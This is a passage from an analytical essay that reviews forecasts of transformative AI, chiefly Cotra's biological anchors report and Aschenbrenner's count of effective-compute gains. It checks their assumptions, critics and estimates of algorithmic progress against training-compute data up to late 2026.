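Some of these systems also need less computation to run than even the low estimates for the brain. Thomson, the legal model with 17 billion active parameters, takes about 2 × (17 × 10⁹) = 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. At 50 tokens a second, much faster than a person can write, that is 1.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about a sixth of Carlsmith's low figure. Thomson cannot do everything a person can, but it shows that software can do some demanding mental work on hardware slower than a brain. Fast hardware has also existed without human-level software. IBM's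 Blue Gene/L supercomputer matched Moravec's estimate of the brain, 10¹⁴ calculations a second, by 2005, and more than twenty years later people still disagree about whether any program has human-level ability.

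## The biological anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work on the brain to forecast when a developer could afford to train a transformative AI model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, put the median date at about 2050 and shaped much of the later debate. In February 2026 *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a post by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concluded that most of the report's assumptions had held up well, but that a bad estimate of one growth rate had made its forecast about twenty years too late.

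Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and how much compute a developer could afford in each later year. The required compute falls as methods improve, and the forecast date is when a developer can first afford it.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra based most of her forecast on this calculation:

1. The brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Cotra guessed that the methods of 2020 needed about ten times as much computation for the same work, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second". This is the time a model takes to process as much information as a person does in one second.
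2. A neural network that computes at this rate would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, judging by the networks of the time.
3. Larger networks need more training data. Extrapolating from language models, a network of this size needs about 10¹³ data points.
4. Each data point takes H subjective seconds, where H is the effective horizon length. This is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse.

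Multiplying these gives 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × H = H × 10²⁹ FLOP. Cotra used probability distributions instead of single values, and hers centre on about H × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Nobody knew what H should be. It might be about one second if predicting the next few words is good enough training, or many years if the model has to learn from the results of long projects. Cotra therefore divided the range from 1 to 10⁹ subjective seconds (about 32 years) into three anchors, each covering a factor of 1,000. She added three anchors based on a human lifetime, the human genome and evolution, and gave each of the six a weight.

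| Anchor | Assumption | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | H is 1 to 10³ seconds | 3 × 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The model needs only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, but a long horizon | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | H is 10³ to 10⁶ seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
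| Long horizon | H is 10⁶ to 10⁹ seconds | 3 × 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None | All the anchors are too low | | 10% |

The three horizon medians in the table come from H × 10³⁰. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* rounds the short one to 10³² and the long one to 10³⁷. It also gives the short horizon a weight of 15 percent and the long horizon 20 percent, while other summaries of the report reverse these weights. The difference in weights hardly matters, because the midpoint of the whole distribution falls within the medium horizon either way.

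The lifetime and evolution anchors show how much the estimate depends on what counts as training. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 years performs about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this to 10²⁸ FLOP, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, but still gave the anchor little weight. For evolution, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each computing on average as much as a nematode worm. If neurons have existed for about 600 million years, her total of 10⁴¹ FLOP implies roughly 5,000 FLOP/s per animal.

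### What a developer could afford

Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly to about $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. She capped it at 1 percent of the GDP of the largest country, after looking at US spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. For most anchors, she expected better methods to halve the compute requirement every two to three years, with the total reduction limited to two to five orders of magnitude.

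After 2025, spending grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, computation per dollar by 1.32 and the efficiency of methods by 1.26 to 1.41. Together, these multiply effective compute by 2.4 to 2.6 a year. The resulting forecast gives an 8 percent chance that a transformative model will be affordable before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

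Cotra's forecast of affordable compute for 2025 was very close. She estimated that a training run of 10²³ FLOP cost about $1 million in 2020, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Five years of falling prices raise that to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published an extension, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. Cotra had assumed that hardware and methods improve at steady rates. Davidson made them depend on how much companies spend on research, and let AI systems do a growing share of that research, so progress speeds up as those systems improve. He was mainly interested in how long takeoff would last. Open Philanthropy's page on the report describes the basic calculation as distance divided by average speed. According to Astral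 Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. His model also brought the median date forward to the early 2040s.

### The gap and the rate

Without feedback or limits, both models reduce to one division:

years = gap in orders of magnitude / growth in orders of magnitude per year

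GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so the medium-horizon anchor was 11 orders of magnitude away in 2020, though Alexander puts the gap at 12. He says Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but that it grew by a factor of 10.7. The table gives the time needed to reach the anchor at each of these rates and at a slower one, a factor of 2.5 a year.

| Growth per year | OOM per year | Years for 9 OOM | Years for 12 OOM | Years for 15 OOM |
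|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.40 | 23 | 30 | 38 |
| 3.6 | 0.56 | 16 | 22 | 27 |
| 10.7 | 1.03 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

If the gap is wrong by three orders of magnitude, the date moves by about 5 years with growth of 3.6 times a year and by 3 years with growth of 10.7 times a year. Replacing 3.6 with 10.7 moves it by 10 years. The change in growth rate has the larger effect, even though it is only a factor of three, because three orders of magnitude are a quarter of the gap, while the higher rate is 85 percent faster in orders of magnitude a year. The rate error also compounds, reaching a factor of almost 700, or 2.8 orders of magnitude, after six years.

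Alexander goes too far in inferring that the choice between horizons hardly matters compared with algorithmic progress. The short and long horizons are six orders of magnitude apart, which is 11 years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, slightly more than the error from the rate. The choice did little harm to Cotra's forecast because she put weight on both sides of the medium horizon, and the high and low anchors roughly cancelled out. A forecast based only on the long horizon would have been much less accurate.

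### Where the rate went wrong

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They trained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

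Cotra then slowed this rate, arriving at a halving time of two to three years. She reasoned that researchers had been competing directly on image classification, whereas nobody could measure progress towards a transformative model, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the forecast, and that many readers would want to change her figure.

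Alexander puts the growth she assumed at 30 percent a year and the real figure at 200 percent, which means tripling each year. He attributes the difference to the choice of task. AlexNet's performance was impressive in 2012 but soon became easy to match, and later research found much faster progress on harder tasks. Taking the 16-month figure at face value would not have corrected the forecast. It implies growth of 1.7 times a year, which shortens a 22-year wait to 18 years, whereas tripling each year shortens it to 13.

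| Input | Cotra's growth per year after 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate of actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.41 | 2.4 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.26 to 1.41 | 3 |

Alexander took his comparison from a 2025 report card on Davidson's model by John Crox. This appears to be *Takeoff Speeds Update*, but its numbers differ from Alexander's. It puts the original estimate of growth in effective compute at about 2.5 times a year, while Alexander gives 3.6, and it puts actual growth at about 12. The 2.5 figure fits better, because Davidson's original settings for spending and software multiply to about 2.3 before any gains in hardware, and Cotra's rates after 2025 give 2.4 to 2.6. Alexander also uses 3.6 for Epoch's measured growth in physical compute, so he may have mixed up two columns of a table.

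The correction changes the share of the error that comes from algorithmic progress. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the difference between 3.6 and 10.7, but only a little over half of the difference between 2.5 and 12. The rest comes from physical compute, which Davidson expected to grow by a factor of about 1.9 a year but which has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year.

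So far, Alexander's diagnosis is right for Cotra's own forecast. She allowed for a rapid increase in spending up to 2025, and her figure for that year was close to the truth. She forecast slow growth in spending only after 2025, and nobody has confirmed a run larger than Grok 4's. Her forecast of algorithmic progress, however, is already clearly too low. If efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year, methods become 243 times more efficient in five years, while her rates give a factor of 3 to 6.

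Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Epoch's growth rates replace the original ones. According to *Takeoff Speeds Update*, the new growth rates alone move the date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The update also cuts the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, which alone gives 2032. With both changes the model gives late 2028, and the final figure of 2030 is an average that also allows for growth to slow.

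The lower requirement rests on a guess that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. *Takeoff Speeds Update* describes this as hard to establish from data. It then applies Davidson's assumption that going from 1 to 100 percent of tasks takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute. A guess of 1 percent would raise the requirement by only about half an order of magnitude. Assuming 1 percent and eight orders of magnitude instead of six would raise it to 10³⁵ and undo most of the reduction. Much of the agreement with current opinion therefore comes from a new estimate of the gap, which is no better tested than Cotra's.

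### The critics and the record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the whole approach in a December 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". Alexander's 2022 review in Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors*, highlighted the two arguments he found most persuasive. The first is that the amount of computation used by biology doesn't indicate how much a machine of a different design needs. The second is that AI advances through unpredictable paradigm changes, which a steady rate of algorithmic progress cannot represent. Yudkowsky argued that if methods had merely become 50 times more efficient since before deep learning, researchers could reproduce any 2021 result with the old methods and 50 times the computing power.

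Alexander says that by 2026 no new paradigm had replaced deep learning, and models had kept improving fairly predictably with effective compute. The largest break was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods replaced about nine tenths of pre-training, which is an effect of one order of magnitude, small compared with a gap of twelve. Yudkowsky also expected transformative AI well before 2050, because he thought researchers would either succeed with deep learning or find something better in the meantime. Alexander thinks this reasoning was basically sound, though that depends on transformative AI arriving early.

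Smooth progress is evidence against the argument about paradigms, but it does not show that the anchors are relevant, because it does not indicate how much compute transformative AI requires. Only the lifetime anchor, the lowest, has had anything like a test. If methods have improved by a factor of 3 a year since 2020, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020's methods. That is 12 times the lifetime anchor's median, and nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5 percent. The short-horizon anchor is still 2.4 orders of magnitude above Grok 4's adjusted compute, and the medium-horizon anchor is 5.4 above it.

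Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind each data point in training, not the length of the tasks a trained model can do. Alexander treats it as task length when he argues that an anchor based on seconds is ruled out because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours. But a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word, with a horizon of about a second, can still complete a task that takes a person hours, which if anything favours the short horizon.

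The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that a complicated model can depend on one or two inputs, and that Cotra's was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long decline in the cost of computation, would continue. That assumption turned out to be one of her most accurate. She assumed that the computation a dollar buys would grow 1.32 times a year, and it has grown 1.35 times a year. Falling prices also account for less of the growth in her forecast than the objection suggests. From 2025 until the early 2040s, spending, prices and methods each contribute between 0.10 and 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. Spending then reaches its cap of 1 percent of GDP, after which falling prices supply about half of the remaining growth. The objection therefore holds against Cotra's probabilities for the second half of the century, but not against her forecast for the next twenty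 years.

Nostalgebraist added, almost in passing, that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a single paper about image classifiers, and this proved to be the more important criticism.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the research group Apollo Research, argued that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it used single values for the rates at which prices and methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is 12 orders of magnitude with a typical error of 3, and that effective compute grows by a factor of exactly 3.6 a year. After 12 years it has grown by 6.7 orders of magnitude, and the chance that this has closed the gap is 4 percent. If the growth rate also has a typical error of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, this adds an error of 2.4 over the 12 years. The combined error rises to √(3² + 2.4²) = 3.8, and the chance doubles to 8 percent.

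Hobbhahn's criticism was correct and easy to address. The fix would have made an early date look less surprising, but it would not have moved the centre of the forecast. Cotra needed a better estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress to do that. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, also predicted that this progress would be faster than she had assumed.

### Bounds and bottom lines

Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, defended his organisation's method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while accepting most of the specific weaknesses that critics had pointed out to him. He valued the method for limiting the range of plausible dates. Training one enormous model with familiar techniques is a brute-force approach, and researchers may find a cheaper one sooner, so the date when brute force becomes affordable can serve as a soft upper bound.

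The evolution anchor sets the model's upper end. Its median requirement is 10⁴¹ FLOP, which five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress would reduce to 10³⁶ by 2100. Cotra assumes that by then computation will be a million times cheaper than in 2020, American GDP will have grown 3 percent a year, and a developer will be able to spend 1 percent of it. That would buy about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, so even repeating evolution would come within a factor of about 5 of being affordable this century.

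10⁴¹ FLOP may not be a true upper limit. The forum post *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report* points out that the figure covers the computation in animals' brains but not their environment. A developer who wanted to repeat evolution would also have to simulate an environment, which might take more computation than simulating the brains. Cotra thought the brains would probably require more, but wrote that she was not confident.

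A commenter on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten retrospective raised a different doubt, that social pressure might have more or less settled the conclusion beforehand. If Cotra had started with a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted other inputs until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter was accusing her of the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not of dishonesty.

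Alexander replied that Cotra had little choice about this input, because Hernandez and Brown's was the only usable study at the time, and that her other inputs were more or less correct. The commenter answered that when Cotra shortened her forecast in 2022, to a median of about 2040, she made about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. She attributed most of them to further thought and discussion, not to events. The model could therefore have produced a much earlier date from the start.

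Cotra's original report supports this last point, since it gave 2040 and 2080 as the most aggressive and most conservative medians she found plausible. With that much freedom, a preference for a particular answer could have influenced her inputs, but the range doesn't show that it did. Alexander notes that her smaller errors all moved the date in the same direction as the large one. Such a preference would produce that pattern, but a handful of errors can easily line up by chance. A record of each input's value before Cotra first saw the result would be a stronger test.

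### Why nobody can score the forecast yet

Transformative AI has not arrived, so Alexander cannot yet check Cotra's date against what happened. He instead compares the date with current opinion, which he describes as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and counts the revised figure of 2030 as a success because it matches.

Agreement with current opinion is a weak test of a forecast, because opinion can be wrong and can change again. Someone who still thought 2050 was the most likely date would conclude by the same method that Cotra's forecast had been about right.

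Cotra's model gave an 8 percent chance that a transformative model would be affordable before 2030. If one appeared in 2029, that would count against Cotra's model but not refute it, because events with an 8 percent chance should happen about one time in twelve.

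## Counting orders of magnitude of effective compute

Cotra's forecast depended on an estimate of how much compute a transformative model would take. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doesn't use such an estimate in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimates the increase in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and compares the gap in their abilities to the gap between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He then argues that developers will increase effective compute by about the same factor again by the end of 2027. He thinks this second increase could well produce models that do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is what he means by artificial general intelligence (AGI).

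### The sum

Aschenbrenner counts gains from more training compute and from algorithms that need less of it. He also describes "unhobbling", meaning changes that get more out of a trained model, such as training it on human feedback, letting it reason step by step or giving it tools.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (OOM) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2, plausibly 3 |
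| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling (outside the total) | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

His best guess for the total is 5 orders of magnitude, although his estimates of 2 for compute and 2 for algorithms add up to only 4. The 5 fits his trend lines better, since he has compute and algorithms each adding about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, which gives 4.8 between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027. That period is about eight months longer than the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

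By his own figures, the second jump will probably be smaller than the first. If each range spans one standard deviation either side of its middle and the errors are independent, the margin rule gives a 27 percent chance that the second total is at least as large as the first when the second is centred on 4.5, the middle of his range. Centring it on 5 raises the chance to 42 percent. A modest shortfall would barely weaken the argument, which needs only a similar jump.

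### What he measured and what he guessed

The compute term has the best support. Aschenbrenner used Epoch AI's estimates of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. His projection depends on spending, since two more orders of magnitude would take a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars, and three would take one costing more than $100 billion.

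Aschenbrenner had no direct measurement of algorithmic progress in the GPT models because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods, so he extrapolated from image classifiers and older language models. He took a rate of about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year from a 2022 study of image classifiers by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives that study's result as 0.4, with an 80 percent interval of 0.24 to 0.78. Over four years, that interval becomes 1.0 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, almost exactly Aschenbrenner's range of 1 to 3. His range therefore covers the uncertainty in the image study but leaves no extra room for differences between image classifiers and language models.

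He lowered the trend's estimate of progress for the years before GPT-4. Four years at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year would give 2, but GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2, and OpenAI has said that it finished pre-training GPT-4 in 2022. That leaves closer to two years of progress, so he treats 1 order of magnitude as a conservative lower bound.

Unhobbling has no agreed measure. Aschenbrenner cites a finding that people rated a small model trained on human feedback as highly as a model more than 100 times larger without that training. Step-by-step reasoning could be worth more than a tenfold increase in compute on mathematics problems, and an Epoch AI survey estimated that several such techniques were each worth a 5- to 30-fold increase on many benchmarks. These figures refer to different tasks, so he sensibly left them out of the total. But his conclusion that AI will replace remote workers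 depends on the change from chatbot to agent, which he does not quantify.

### Four ways to measure algorithmic progress

Estimates of algorithmic progress since 2024 range from about 2 times a year to about 60, partly because researchers have measured different things.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 results on two standard collections of text, from language models released between 2012 and 2023, to estimate how much pre-training improved beyond what extra compute explained. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, which is equivalent to effective compute growing 2.8 times a year. The 95 percent interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, or growth of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year.

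The method cannot easily separate the effects of compute and algorithms because the two have grown together. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges that this kind of model also treats all developers as equally skilled at any given time. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, the model may attribute progress to the wrong cause. Parker Whitfill has argued that growth could be up to nine times slower than estimated.

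Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured general ability instead of text prediction. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and then fitted

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute and b the quality of its algorithms. The slope k is the gain in capability from more compute alone. To find it, they compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta, since models in the same family share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 a year.

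The result is very sensitive to the slope k because the exponent is divided by it. For the same rise in b, a slope of 0.20 gives 4.4 times a year and a slope of 0.12 gives 12. A smaller k also attributes more of the past improvement to algorithms, so the full difference is larger. Llama 2 alone implies 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1 implies 20. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 to 50 times a year, and they all depend on a slope estimated from 12 models.

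The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly a capability becomes cheaper to reproduce after some developer has reached it:

1. Choose a score on an index that averages ten benchmarks.
2. Find the first model to reach it, and then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before.
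3. Fit a line to the logarithm of their compute over time.
4. Repeat for other scores and combine the slopes.

For models from 2023 to 2025, the median slope is 16 times a year, and the average using the author's subjective weights is about 60. One score level, with a rate of 30,000 times a year, raises that average substantially. Grok-3 was the first model to reach that level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute, which partly explains the high rate. Without that level, the average falls to about 25 and the median hardly changes.

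Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, considers the MIRI figures too high because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and reasoning models replace some training compute with compute at the time of use. He agrees, however, that 3 times a year is too low for catching up. The disagreement is smaller than the headline figures suggest. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* forecast that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, would fall by a factor of 20 within a year, while Shah forecast a factor of about 13.

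Catching up to an existing model is easier than building the first one, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Aschenbrenner's sum is about the company training the most capable model. Distillation helps that company much less, because it has no better model to copy.

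In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains in algorithmic efficiency. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The team also trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's compute advantage grew from 7.9 times to 29 times as they raised the level of performance the models had to reach.

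Gundlach and colleagues estimate, by extrapolation, that at the compute scale of 2023 the switch from LSTMs to early transformers multiplied effective compute by 352. Better balancing of model size and data contributes another factor of 3.7, and the remaining inventions a factor of 2.6. Together they multiply effective compute by about 3,400, or 2.1 times a year since 2012. At a small scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions might yield a factor of only about 20. The larger estimate relies on extrapolating the LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude in compute, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that it is sensitive to the slopes they measured.

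### Four years at each rate

The table adds four years of algorithmic progress at each rate to two orders of magnitude of compute, the increase Aschenbrenner considered very likely.

| What the rate measures | Growth per year | OOM in four years | Total with 2 OOM of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known inventions compared with an LSTM | 2.1 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Pre-training, by text prediction | 3 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
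| Pre-training and later stages, by benchmarks | 6 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| Catching up, median | 16 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Catching up, weighted average | 60 | 7.1 | 9.1 |

At 3 times a year, the total is below 4.5 orders of magnitude, the lowest figure for the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, while at 60 times a year it is 1.5 times the highest figure. Over four years, the two rates differ by 5.2 orders of magnitude, which is more than the whole jump Aschenbrenner expects, so the choice of rate alone can determine the forecast.

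Part of this error cancels if the same rate applies to both periods. Suppose that only two years of algorithmic progress separate GPT-2 from GPT-4, as Aschenbrenner suggests, and that compute grew by 3.7 orders of magnitude between them. If algorithms gain r orders of magnitude a year, four more years with two orders of magnitude of compute match the first jump when

2 + 4r = 3.7 + 2r

This gives r = 0.85, or a factor of about 7 per year, if compute grows by two orders of magnitude. If compute grows by three, r needs to be only 0.35, or a factor of 2.2 per year. The 2024 estimate is a factor of about 3 per year, so the forecast of an equal jump holds with three orders of magnitude of compute but fails with two.

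The cancellation doesn't apply if someone uses the older rate of 3 times a year for the first jump and a catch-up rate for the second. The second jump would then look much larger simply because the measure had changed. It would also include some unhobbling, because the catch-up rate includes post-training.

### Whether the terms can be added

Adding orders of magnitude assumes that an algorithm multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are evidence against this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an extreme alternative, in which capability is

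C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. Here, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. If A and T start equal, and algorithms then improve by two orders of magnitude while compute grows by one, capability rises by two orders of magnitude instead of three.

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers with two older designs. The advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 percent a year, while the advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. The advantage over the LSTM can grow without any new invention because it comes from training larger models.

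Aschenbrenner's sum starts at GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs to transformers happened before his period. That switch accounts for 72 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found, measured in orders of magnitude. The other inventions together give a gain of 3.7 × 2.6, or about one order of magnitude, which is the bottom of his range for GPT-2 to GPT-4.

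The comparison leaves out better training data, which may be the largest part of what people call algorithmic progress. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that remains after accounting for compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a small-scale test that compared improvements in model design since GPT-2 with improvements in public training data. On a naive reading of the results, better data explains most of the progress from 2019 to 2024.

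If that is right, the trend depends on developers continuing to find or generate better data. Aschenbrenner named a data shortage as one of the main risks to his forecast. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and a widely used copy of the public internet has only about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. He expected developers to solve the problem but saw a "very real chance" that progress would stall.

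The gains from individual improvements also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured gives a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times better. Adding the logarithms of the separate gains would have overstated the combined gain by 0.44 orders of magnitude.

A sum can also add one company's compute to another company's algorithmic improvements, and so describe a model that nobody has trained. xAI trained Grok 4 with about 24 times GPT-4's compute, but Grok 4 scores 2.51 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, the same as OpenAI's o3 and below GPT-5's 2.65. Transformer reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked the algorithmic improvements other companies had made.

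There is still a good argument for treating the sum as an approximation, because developers have increased compute and improved algorithms together, so the compute needed to benefit from new methods has usually been available. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that researchers may have favoured methods that work well at large scale because compute was growing, and that they might look for other kinds of methods if compute stopped growing. The sum is least reliable for a future in which algorithms advance much faster than compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* adds that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

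### Whether equal sums bring equal gains

Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He calls the comparison highly imperfect. Human ages are also a poor scale for measuring models, because GPT-4 could beat most high-school students in exams and still fail at tasks they find easy.

Benchmarks provide better evidence. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Each order of magnitude adds 0.39 units on average, which supports the idea that equal multiples of compute produce equal steps in capability. But a unit on this scale has no fixed practical meaning. Each added unit multiplies the length of task a model can complete by a roughly constant factor, so the same progress can look linear on this scale and exponential in task length.

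The size of the jump also doesn't show that it would reach AGI. Aschenbrenner relies on the intuition that a model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 is beyond GPT-2 would match an expert. If methods improved threefold a year between 2020 and GPT-4's release, five orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-4 is equivalent to about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is close to Cotra's short-horizon anchor and almost three orders of magnitude below her medium-horizon one.

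In an addendum, Aschenbrenner gives a second argument that does not require the jumps to be equal. He says that if nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, the uncertainty should be spread over orders of magnitude rather than years. He expects more than ten orders of magnitude of growth this decade and much slower growth afterwards, which would put the most likely date within the decade. If the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-4, gaining five of them by the end of 2027 gives a 42 percent chance of meeting it by then. If the range is 20 orders of magnitude wide, the chance is 25 percent. The argument makes an early date reasonable to consider, but the probability depends on a range that nobody has measured.

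### A hundred times per generation

A simpler method is to count OpenAI's GPT generations, each of which supposedly used about 100 times more training compute than the last. The estimates above, with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, give increases of 75-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 70-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The ratios agree well, but the time between models varies. GPT-3 followed GPT-2 after about 15 months, which implies growth of about 28 times a year, while GPT-4 took almost three years, which implies 4.6 times a year. Aschenbrenner explains the first increase as a one-time catch-up, as OpenAI went from a small experiment to using a whole data centre. The rule therefore described when OpenAI chose to use a new model number, and was not a reason to expect the next step to be as large.

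For GPT-4.5, half a step would mean 10 times GPT-4's compute, or 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is close to the hardware-based estimate of 2.3 × 10²⁶, though Epoch's list has a much lower figure. The rule failed for GPT-5, which probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer reports that a hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have taken about 800,000 H100s running for months, but OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025.

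Two hundredfold increases from GPT-4 would put GPT-6 Astra's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The estimate from its reported chips is only 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 130 times lower, even assuming a seven-month training run. Josh You of Epoch AI thought a hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, but it would require computing capacity to grow about fivefold each year.

### The record to late 2026

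Compute has grown about as fast as Aschenbrenner expected. His trend implies an increase of 1.2 orders of magnitude over GPT-4 by July 2025, when Grok 4 reached 1.4. By September 2026 the trend implies 1.75, and Astra's estimated compute is 1.3 to 1.9 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's, depending on how long the run lasted. Reaching two orders of magnitude over GPT-4 by the end of 2027 would take a run about 4 times as large as Grok 4's, which looks achievable, while reaching three would take one 42 times as large.

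The total is much harder to check. From March 2023 to September 2026, algorithmic progress would have added 1.7 orders of magnitude if efficiency improved by a factor of 3 each year, 2.7 at a factor of 6, and 6.2 at a factor of 60. With compute included, developers have gained somewhere between 3 and 8 orders of magnitude, compared with the 5 he predicted. The forecast could be on schedule, or developers could have passed 5 orders of magnitude long ago without clearly reaching AGI.

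Measured ability offers another check on Aschenbrenner's trend of about one order of magnitude a year. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With their average slope, that gain equals 2.7 orders of magnitude of compute, and their three model families give a range of 2.3 to 3.8. Aschenbrenner's trend would have given 2.4 over the 29 months between the two models. Progress was therefore at least as fast as his trend implied, even though GPT-5 probably used at most a few times as much training compute as GPT-4.

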